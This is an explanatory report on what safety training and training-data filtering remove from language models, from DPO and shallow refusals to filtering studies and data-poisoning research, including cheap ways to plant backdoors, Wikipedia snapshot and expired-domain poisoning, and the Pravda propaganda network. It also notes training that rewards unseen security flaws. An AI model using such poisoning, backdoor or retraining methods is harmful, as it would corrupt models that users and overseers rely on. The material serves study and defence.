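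Suppose 20 percent of the programs a chatbot writes have a security flaw that no rater can see. If secure and insecure programs get the same reward, training leaves the share at 20 percent. But if the insecure programs are shorter, and raters like that enough to give them 0.3 points more reward, training with β at 0.5 raises the share to 31 percent, even though no rater has knowingly approved a flaw.

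**Harmless parts of a harmful plan.** A person can carry out some dangerous projects largely by asking ordinary questions. A rater who sees one question about buying lab equipment has no reason to mark down a helpful answer. Lambert says that developers normally collect a preference only on the last reply in a conversation. The rater can read the earlier messages in that conversation, but not what the same person asked last week or from another account.

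It isn't clear that raters should want a refusal in such cases, since most people who ask about lab equipment have good reasons. Anthropic's reviewers thought that Opus 5 sometimes assumed a good purpose too readily when a request was ambiguous, although in child safety conversations it refused once later messages made a bad purpose clear. OpenAI says its safeguards are now better at taking several conversations into account, which is a job for monitoring systems more than for raters.

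### Toxic language before and after DPO

A refusal doesn't show whether a model has lost the information or still has it. To find out, researchers have compared models' internal workings before and after training.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) did this with toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small model OpenAI released in 2019. The model processes text in 24 layers, each with 4,096 units called neurons. An active neuron makes some words more likely and others less likely.

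The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognize toxicity from the model's internal numbers, using about 560,000 online comments labeled for toxicity. The classifier was right 94 percent of the time. They then looked for neurons that pushed those numbers in the direction linked to toxicity, and found some that promoted insults and swear words.

Next, they trained the model with DPO on pairs of sentence continuations, always treating the nontoxic one as preferred. They had generated 24,576 pairs with software, so this experiment tests the training method rather than human judgment. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke extremely toxic text, the average score from an automatic toxicity detector fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

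DPO had hardly changed the model's parameters. Every part of the model scored above 0.99 for similarity to its earlier version, on a scale where 1 means that two sets of numbers point in exactly the same direction. The toxic neurons were still there but were less active, because many tiny changes in earlier layers had combined to steer the model's processing away from them. A small adjustment to the finished model, with no further training, brought the toxicity score back up to 0.458.

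Lee and colleagues suspect the changes were so small because of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty protects what the model learned in pretraining, including the toxic material.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 medium and three newer models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B. In each original model, they set only the toxic neurons to the activity levels they had after DPO. This produced just 2.5 to 24 percent of DPO's full effect. In Llama, changing 256 toxic neurons lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.488, whereas DPO lowered it to 0.241.

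The rest of the effect came from slight shifts across all the neurons. About half moved the model away from toxicity and the others moved it closer, with a net reduction in toxicity. The earlier explanation, which focused on a few toxic neurons, was incomplete. But Yang and colleagues found that the neurons' outgoing connections had barely changed, with similarity scores of 0.99, so their results don't suggest that DPO deleted anything.

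Toxic language is only a partial proxy for dangerous knowledge. A model has to recognize swear words to interpret what people write, even if it never uses them, and it may store chemical instructions differently.

### Fine-tuning as a thin layer

Researchers rarely know exactly what a large model learned in pretraining, which makes it hard to tell whether later training has removed any of it. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by using small models whose abilities they had chosen. In one experiment, they took a model that could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different letter.

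The model usually kept its old ability and added a small adjustment, which the researchers call a wrapper. For example, if every training string contains three more b's than a's, a model that can already count a's can get the number of b's right by adding three. It seems to have learned to count b's, but it fails on strings without this pattern.

Several tests showed that the model still had the old ability. Removing a few neurons or connections could bring it back, and a simple classifier could still recover the old answers from the model's internal numbers. A little more training on the original kind of data restored the ability much faster than a model would learn it from scratch. The researchers found similar results with language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

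These models were tiny, and they learned from examples instead of ratings. The experiments show that a model can appear to have lost an ability it still has, but they can't show how often this happens in a commercial chatbot. The same uncertainty applies to backdoors, which later training might hide without removing.

### Safety training and the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two chatbots that companies had already trained to refuse, the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. About 96 percent of Llama's answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize," and about 97 percent of Gemma's opened with "I am unable."

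The researchers then compared the probabilities that each chatbot and its base model assigned to each token in harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly for the first few tokens but much less after that, so safety training had mostly changed how an answer begins.

Starting a model's answer with the first words of a refusal is often enough to make it refuse. The base versions of Llama and Gemma, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 and 85.4 percent of the instructions. When the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot," the rates fell to 2.1 and 1.0 percent. The models had already learned in pretraining that people who begin this way usually go on to decline.

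The penalty for drift helps explain why training would go no further than this. The total penalty is the sum of the changes at each token. If the chatbot in the earlier example raises the chance of a refusal from 30 to 99.9 percent by changing only its opening words, the penalty is about 0.6 points with β at 0.5. The rest of the refusal adds almost nothing to the penalty, because the base model would have continued it in much the same way.

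Qi and colleagues also blame the training data. People who write example answers don't begin with dangerous instructions and then switch to a refusal. In RLHF, the reward model scores only what the chatbot writes. Once nearly every answer to a harmful request opens with a refusal, training has almost no harmful answers left to penalize.

Raters' habits could make this worse. Lambert lists "prefix bias" as a known problem with preference data, meaning that the beginning of an answer influences raters' choices too much.

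### Evidence of deeper change

Training can affect more than the start of an answer. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. After this training, their models differed from the base model further into harmful text and often resisted common jailbreaks better.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a larger effect from a version of DPO that trains in stages. The researchers measured how much training lowered the probability of each of the first 128 tokens in 200 unsafe answers. Across three models, the total reduction was about three times as large as with standard DPO. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of safety training has usually faded, the average reduction was 9.0 on the study's scale, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

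This is good evidence that feedback training doesn't have to be shallow. But the study measured how unlikely an unsafe answer had become, and a model can still contain the information in an answer it is very unlikely to give.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that chatbots can recognize harmful text while writing it. Partway through a harmful answer, the researchers inserted a marker that normally opens the chatbot's turn, then examined the model's internal numbers at that point. The further the answer had gone, the more clearly those numbers distinguished it from a harmless one. The signal was much weaker in the ordinary words of the answer. A developer could use this signal to stop an answer midway, but a model that recognizes dangerous text may still be able to write it.

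No comparable published study appears to have looked inside the largest chatbots of 2026 for dangerous knowledge, but Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 5.5 suggests the company does not believe that refusal training removes dangerous abilities. Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known types of chemical and biological weapons, and released it with extra biological safeguards. It also used a version with reduced safety training to test how well the model could run a covert influence campaign.

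### Why it matters who controls the model

People can circumvent refusals or train them away. How much this matters depends on what else stands between a user and the model.

A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can add other protections. OpenAI combines GPT-6 Astra's refusals with classifiers that check for dangerous content, and looks for misuse afterward. OpenAI says Astra can apply stricter limits to users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

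These layers can make up for an imperfect refusal rate. Astra failed to refuse 8.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. If a classifier missed one in ten of those, fewer than 1 percent of all the requests would get through. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the two make unrelated mistakes, and a request that gets past the model may well get past the classifier too.

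Persistence also matters, because if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A company can close the account if it notices the first few attempts, and it can update its safeguards after finding a weakness. After OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had become less resistant to jailbreaks, it changed when they refuse high-risk requests, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

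Anthropic says the classifiers around Claude Fable 5.1 will continue to block some harmless uses as a precaution. Ordinary users can therefore fail to get an answer even if the model itself rarely refuses harmless requests.

Suppression may be enough if users can reach the model only through the company's service and the service reliably blocks a set of instructions, even though the model could still produce them. The knowledge can also be useful, since a chatbot needs some of it to warn people about products they shouldn't mix.

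Publishing a model's weights, which are its learned parameters, removes most of this protection. Anyone can then download the model, run it without the company's classifiers and retrain it. The developer can't recall those copies or see how people use them. Artificial Analysis tests such models without safety classifiers to simulate what a motivated user could do. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model anyone can modify needs safeguards that survive modification. It reports that existing methods of protecting a finished model fail after at most several hundred steps of hostile retraining, while its own models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000.

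## What can be removed by filtering the training data itself?

Filtering can remove specialized knowledge that appears in a small part of the training data, such as laboratory methods for modifying viruses. It works less well on toxic language, and even less well on false statements because they look so much like true ones.

*Deep Ignorance* is one of the most detailed public tests of filtering training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, one on ordinary web text and others on the same text without documents about dangerous biology. The models were otherwise alike, so any large difference in their knowledge should come from the missing documents. The filtered models withstood far more hostile retraining than models with safeguards added later.

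### A keyword list and a classifier

The researchers started with 15,231 scientific papers on subjects related to biological weapons. They had Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, pick out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing and check that each one was related to biological risk. After dropping terms that were too common in general biology, they had 6,178 left.

A program then searched about 410 million documents for these terms and kept every document that contained fewer than two of them. The strong version of the filter deleted all the others, about 35 million documents, or 8.42 percent of the collection.

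In a test, the list caught about 98 percent of risky documents, but it also caught many harmless ones. Its terms include "coronaviruses," "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics," so a news story about flu shots could easily contain two of them.

A weaker version of the filter sends suspicious documents to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained on nearly 200,000 labeled examples. Dangerous information also appears outside scientific papers, so they had an AI model rewrite the risky papers as lectures, exams and articles, and trained the classifier on those too. The classifier estimates the probability that a document is risky, and the filter keeps a suspicious document only if that probability is below about 1 percent.

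With a cutoff of 50 percent, this filter removed only 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents, so most of what the strong filter deleted was probably harmless.

The human judgment that helped keep text out of these models' training data came from experts who had sorted scientific papers, not from raters comparing chatbot answers. Once the researchers had those papers, running both filtering stages on all the training data added only 0.83 percent to the computation needed for training.

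### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. To reach that total, the models trained on filtered data went through some of the text more than once.

The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of fairly harmless multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about biology related to weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gives a score of 46 percent, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they gave the model each option separately and checked which one it gave the highest probability.

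| Filter | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Keyword list only | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Keyword list, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% |

Guessing would score about 25 percent on the first two tests. When the model couldn't compare the options, filtering lowered its score to roughly that level. On the ordinary multiple-choice test, the keyword list removed only about 42 percent of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of the remaining lead may come from general skill at multiple-choice tests.

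The filter had little effect on general knowledge. But the unfiltered model got fewer than half of the biology questions right, so there wasn't much biology knowledge to remove. Commercial chatbots in 2026 are far more capable, and the experiment can't show how well the same filter would work on them.

### Teaching the model what it missed

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model so that dangerous text disrupts its internal processing. The two methods worked about equally well before anyone tried to undo them.

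The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 risky papers, for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' biology scores. Wikipedia articles on unrelated subjects can't teach a model much virology, so the knowledge must have survived circuit breaking, much as it tends to survive refusal training.

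A determined person could still teach a filtered model the missing material. The 10,000 training steps took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that running the attack longer would cost little. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP papers and questions, which also cover other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to put together, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

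### Using information in the prompt

The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use dangerous information when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well. A chatbot with web search could therefore find the information its developer had filtered out.

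Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, so it complements data filtering. But no combination of the two worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model on the risky papers and gave it the abstract.

How much this matters depends on what help a person needs. The researchers point out that someone who can find a page through a chatbot's search tool could probably find it without the chatbot. But that person might not be able to understand or apply it alone. The researchers also see a use for this weakness, since a company could connect its chatbot to a database of sensitive papers only for trusted scientists.

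In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, the study's co-lead author is wary of relying on filtering alone. O'Brien worries that companies treat it as a robust solution for models whose weights they publish, and expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve.

### Removing words instead of pages

Deleting whole documents wastes harmless text. An article about growing vegetables in water might mention salmonella in one sentence. A developer who wants to remove medical knowledge must either lose the article's gardening advice or let the model learn a little medicine.

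Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove only the tokens related to the unwanted subject from the training data. Their models, which had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to know much about weapons, so they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

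Nobody can label billions of tokens by hand, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which match a recognizable topic. They found 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2. They labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated any of them, so the filter could remove the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. Labeling the full collection this way would have cost too much, so they trained a small classifier to predict the labels.

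They tried two ways of filtering a labeled token. In loss masking, the model reads the token but doesn't learn to predict it. Removal, which worked better, replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

Rathi and Radford report that removal caused a compute slowdown of more than 7,000 times for their largest model, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. The slowdown is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. They estimated the second quantity by measuring how well unfiltered models predict such text after different amounts of training.

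In these experiments, the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. By that rule, the 7,000-fold figure means that the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 21 million parameters. With document filtering, it would match an unfiltered model with about 330 million. The researchers' smallest model had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure appears to depend on extending their trend line to models smaller than any they trained.

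The 7,000-fold figure also doesn't measure how much effort an attacker would need to restore the knowledge. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical text, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model.

The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They also answered common health questions correctly 10 to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model (the paper's figures vary). But they still tried to answer, and one wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Removing a subject from the training data can therefore make a chatbot less accurate about it, unless the developer also teaches it to decline questions on that subject.

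Rathi and Radford trained their filtered and unfiltered models to refuse health questions and answer other requests. On new health questions, the model with token removal refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it didn't refuse noticeably more of the other requests. The model with document filtering learned the distinction badly and refused other requests almost as often as health questions.

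A model can learn to refuse questions on a subject that was filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford think this is because it only has to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, their filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer would probably struggle to train such a model to discuss one medical specialty and refuse another.

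The method also depends on accurate labels. When the researchers flipped a small share of them, filtering became much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but the model then gets worse at other subjects too.

### Training against the removed text

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also targeted medicine, filtering out the most medical documents until 20 percent of all tokens were gone. It then used the most medical of the deleted text in training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it added one step of gradient ascent, which made that text less likely instead of more likely.

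They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. For models with about 1 billion parameters, the necessary amounts of text were:

| Method | Medical text needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 1 time |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2 times |
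| DETER | 2.09 million tokens | 20 times |

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at 1 billion. DETER also made the models somewhat worse at biology, though it reduced their performance in medicine much more.

Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as 16 long novels, and an attacker could easily collect that much from medical papers. DETER's lead over token filtering was also less durable on medical questions, where the two methods gave about the same results by the end of a longer round of fine-tuning.

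Document filtering looks far weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where it withstood 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. The two results don't contradict each other, because the studies differed in model size, subject and how they measured recovery. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted the text of medical papers. A model can probably get better at predicting papers by picking up their standard phrases before it learns many facts.

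### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data. Filtering lowered a model's accuracy on weapons-related questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities. Anthropic calls this a 33 percent reduction because guessing would give 25 percent, so the model's lead over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8.

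The experiment also shows how hard it is to evaluate a filter in advance. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on test documents written by an AI model. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules about what to flag. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they ran a smaller classifier first and had Claude check the documents it flagged. In pretraining, this combination slightly raised the model's score on weapons questions, while the small classifier alone lowered it. The researchers suspect that the test documents were too different from real ones.

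Filtering removes knowledge for every user, including researchers who need it to develop vaccines. Anthropic's more recent *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a more flexible method that gives a model extra neurons for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on text about virology, only the virology neurons learn from it. The developer can later delete those neurons or leave them in for trusted users, so a model with four sensitive subjects has 16 possible versions.

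In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, deleting the neurons worked about as well as filtering. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. The company warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them.

OpenAI has filtered the training data of released models. The model card for gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI published in 2025, reports that the company removed harmful content, especially about dangerous biology, with filters built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI used about half as much text from several biology datasets. That should weaken the model's knowledge of biology, but a fact that appears in many documents would probably survive. The GPT-5 system card mentions classifiers that help keep out harmful material, such as sexual content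 involving minors, but doesn't state how much they removed.

Outsiders can't tell how well the major developers' filtering worked. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that no major developer had explained exactly what it filtered, how much it removed or how it measured the results. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), their co-author Stella Biderman calls the companies "incredibly secretive" and gives competition and copyright as reasons.

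### When toxic text helps

Removing bad text can sometimes make later correction harder. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. An automatic detector scored the results from 0 to 100, where higher scores are more toxic:

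| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A request to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before any correction, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on clean text. After every kind of correction, it was less toxic. DPO, a form of preference training, lowered its toxicity score by 22 points and the clean model's by only 2.5.

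Steering, the most effective correction, shifts a model's internal numbers away from toxicity while it generates text. Strong steering also made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weaker steering lowered its toxicity score to 16.3 with almost no loss in prediction, compared with 36.3 for the clean model.

Li and colleagues attribute the result to how models store concepts. A model stores more concepts than it can keep separate, so a rare concept overlaps with unrelated ones, and suppressing it disturbs them too. They showed in a tiny model that a pattern becomes more distinct as it appears more often in training. They also found that a simple classifier could recognize toxicity more accurately from the internal numbers of a model trained with 4chan data than from those of a model trained without it.

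With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up about 10 percent of the training data, and it rose beyond that. Li and colleagues advise developers to experiment to find the right amount for their own models. The models they tested were small, and 4chan is an extreme source.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that their results were the opposite because they filtered a different kind of content. Rudeness requires no precise information, so a model can learn it from scattered examples that remain after filtering. A laboratory method is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never reads them is unlikely to work it out. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, a developer could reasonably remove papers on making viruses more dangerous while keeping some insults.

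### Why false statements are harder to filter

These filters look for topics, so they can't separate false statements from true ones on the same topic. "Vinegar disinfects a counter as well as bleach" contains almost the same words as "Vinegar doesn't disinfect a counter as well as bleach," so a keyword list would remove both or neither.

Developers also filter for quality, which is different from filtering for accuracy or danger. The web collection that O'Brien and colleagues started with had already passed through a quality filter, and Rathi and Radford used a collection of educational web pages. A quality classifier can learn to recognize clear writing and the style of reliable publishers, so it would probably keep a well-written page with the vinegar claim and might discard a forum post that corrects the claim in broken English. Favoring trusted websites has a similar weakness, because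 it can keep errors published on those sites and discard facts published on less reliable ones.

To filter for truth, a developer would have to check the claims on each page. The fast fact-checker that Meta's researchers built for training needs just under five seconds per answer. At five seconds per document, checking the 410 million documents in *Deep Ignorance* would take 65 years one at a time, or 24 days with 1,000 checkers running at once. The training text for GPT-5.5 is at least 20 times larger. Checking it would be expensive, though a large company could perhaps afford it.

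The checker would also make mistakes. Google DeepMind's AI fact-checker judged 87.7 percent of sentences correctly. Suppose it is equally accurate on true and false sentences, and that 20 of every 1,000 sentences on the web are false. It would catch about 18 of the false sentences and wrongly flag about 120 true ones, so nearly nine out of ten deletions would be mistakes. But the share of false sentences in the remaining text would fall from 2 percent to about 0.3 percent. A developer with plenty of text might accept losing that many true sentences.

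The calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are random, which they almost certainly aren't. Like a fact-checking reward, a checker that searches the web will approve a false claim if the pages it finds repeat it, so filtering could leave the most popular myths in the training data. The checker may also reject true statements that few pages support, such as a new discovery or a fact about an obscure person, and filtering would then remove them.

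Whether a false statement should be filtered out depends on its context. A page that debunks a false claim has to state it. Deleting the whole page would also delete the correction, and deleting only the false sentence could make it unclear what is being corrected. Novels contain false statements on purpose, and an old article may have been accurate when it was published.

A model may also need to know a misconception in order to correct a user who believes it. The results on toxic text make this plausible, but Li and colleagues did not test false claims. They suggest that others study whether the findings apply to other kinds of unwanted text.

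*Deep Ignorance*, the token-filtering study and DETER all removed text about particular subjects. None tested whether removing false statements makes a model more accurate. The closest evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who added false text instead. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the risky biology papers with subtle errors in one version and obvious errors in another, and mixed the results into the last stage of training. They hypothesized that teaching a model incorrect information would make it more resistant to hostile fine-tuning than filtering alone.

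The false papers seemed to slow such fine-tuning slightly, but the researchers found no convincing evidence that adding them worked better than filtering alone. Models trained on them often scored higher on the biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the papers made the models more familiar with biology, which helped them guess. They also think the models did not learn a consistent false belief from the errors, because Claude had rewritten each paper separately. If so, scattered mistakes on the web may do less harm than the same mistake repeated on many pages.

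## How can outsiders corrupt the text a chatbot learns from?

Outsiders can corrupt a chatbot's training text by publishing false pages, or altering existing ones, before a developer copies them. In experiments, a few hundred planted documents were enough to give a model a simple hidden behavior. But in the best-known real cases, false text seems to have reached chatbots mainly through live search, which doesn't change the model.

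### Who can place text in a training set

Anyone who owns a website, posts on a forum or edits Wikipedia can write text that a crawler may later collect. Data poisoning researchers used to assume that an attacker could get bad material into a dataset, and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gave the first practical demonstration that someone with little money or skill could get it in.

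Researchers found one weakness in datasets that consist of web addresses instead of saved content. Each user of such a dataset downloads the content again, sometimes years after someone compiled the list. By then, some owners have let their domain names expire, and anyone who buys those names can put anything at the old addresses. For each of ten popular datasets, less than $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 percent of the content. These datasets contained images, most of them with captions, so the result is only indirect evidence about the text that chatbots learn from.

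Wikipedia has a different weakness, which matters more for chatbots because many language models train on it. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers use saved copies of the encyclopedia that Wikipedia produces on a regular schedule. If a false edit is live when the copying program reaches the article, it stays in the saved copy even after a volunteer fixes the page. Carlini and colleagues estimated that someone who predicted the schedule could get false edits into the saved copies of 6.5 percent of English articles. They acknowledge that editing limits and blocked accounts would probably keep a real attacker below that figure. Of the 35 other languages they studied, 22 were easier targets than English.

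The researchers bought some expired domains, left them empty and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have corrupted. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used this method, and found none.

### 250 documents

Earlier experiments measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data, and one of them let the attacker control 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below. If the percentage decided the outcome, large models would be fairly safe because they train on so much text.

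Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of planted documents matters instead. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for efficient training. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice that amount, making eight combinations of model and data. They ran each combination three times with each of 100, 250 and 500 planted documents, for 72 training runs in total.

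The planted documents taught the model a backdoor that made it write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, or how hard the text is to predict. A perplexity of 50 means that predicting each token is as hard as guessing among 50 equally likely options. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly broken.

The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 and with 500. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

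A planted document was 1,680 tokens long on average, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Divided by the 260 billion tokens that the largest model trained on, that is 0.00016 percent. The last column of this table shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if the percentage had to stay the same as in the smallest model:

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a share of 0.0035% |
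|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

250 poisoned documents were enough to corrupt even the largest model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution of the poisoned text. They conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a bigger dataset gives an attacker more places to plant text while the number of documents needed stays about the same.

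Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, the researchers taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of planted text from 0.1 to 5 percent, but how often the trigger worked still depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

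### What the experiment leaves open

The 72 runs tested only one planted behavior, producing gibberish. An attacker could use that to sabotage a chatbot, but it might take more documents to teach a behavior more useful to the attacker, such as adding a security flaw to certain programs. The models were also far smaller than the best ones of 2026. GPT-5.5's training text exceeds 10 trillion tokens, so 250 such documents would make up at most about 0.000004 percent of it, and the pattern may not hold at that scale.

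The researchers also put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. Laboratories keep only one in 10 to 20 pages, so if planted pages were kept at the same rate, an attacker would have to publish 2,500 to 5,000 of them for 250 to survive. A quality filter would probably reject gibberish more often than other text. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later stages that turn a model into a chatbot.

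It's also unclear whether the finding applies to false facts. An odd trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicts the planted documents. But accurate pages on disinfectants would contradict a false claim about vinegar, so 250 planted pages might make little difference. They could matter much more on a subject that hardly anyone writes about.

### False medical information

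In the best-known test with false facts, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack by adding false medical information to a popular training dataset. AHRQ PSNet describes the simulation in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). According to NYU Langone, the New York medical center where team member Eric Oermann works as a neurosurgeon, the dataset was the Pile, and corrupting as little as 0.001 percent of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

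That is one token in 100,000, about six times the share that 250 documents made up in the training data of the largest model in the gibberish experiment. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses, reports that harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8 percent. The effect was modest compared with a backdoor that works almost every time, but these falsehoods needed no trigger, so an ordinary patient could receive one.

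The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests. This is plausible because a broad test may contain few or no questions on the exact subjects an attacker chose. A hospital that compared models only by their test scores could pick a poisoned one without noticing.

Alber and colleagues also built a check that compares medical claims in the model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of known relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content, and about four in five of its warnings were correct. If harmful answers are rarer in ordinary use than in the simulation, a larger share of its warnings will be false alarms.

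This check works on any model, and the user doesn't need to know what the model trained on. But it doesn't remove the false information from the model, and it depends on an accurate graph. Researchers build such graphs from medical literature, which an attacker could also target. Yang, Xu and colleagues investigate whether someone could use a language model to do this in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*.

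### The Pravda network

The most disputed real campaign involves the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread Russian propaganda and are unconnected to the newspaper of that name. In 2025, the network had about 150 domains aimed at 49 countries and had published 3.6 million articles in the previous year, according to a report by the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, archived in the AI Incident Database. The network collects its stories from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing its own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

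Few people seem to read these sites. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, suspected that the real audience was AI systems and named the tactic "LLM grooming." *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article by the group's researchers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes only a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda.

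NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in March 2025, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, on 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. It reported that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33 percent of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025). They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions from Manchester and Bern, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers cited a Pravda site to support a false claim.

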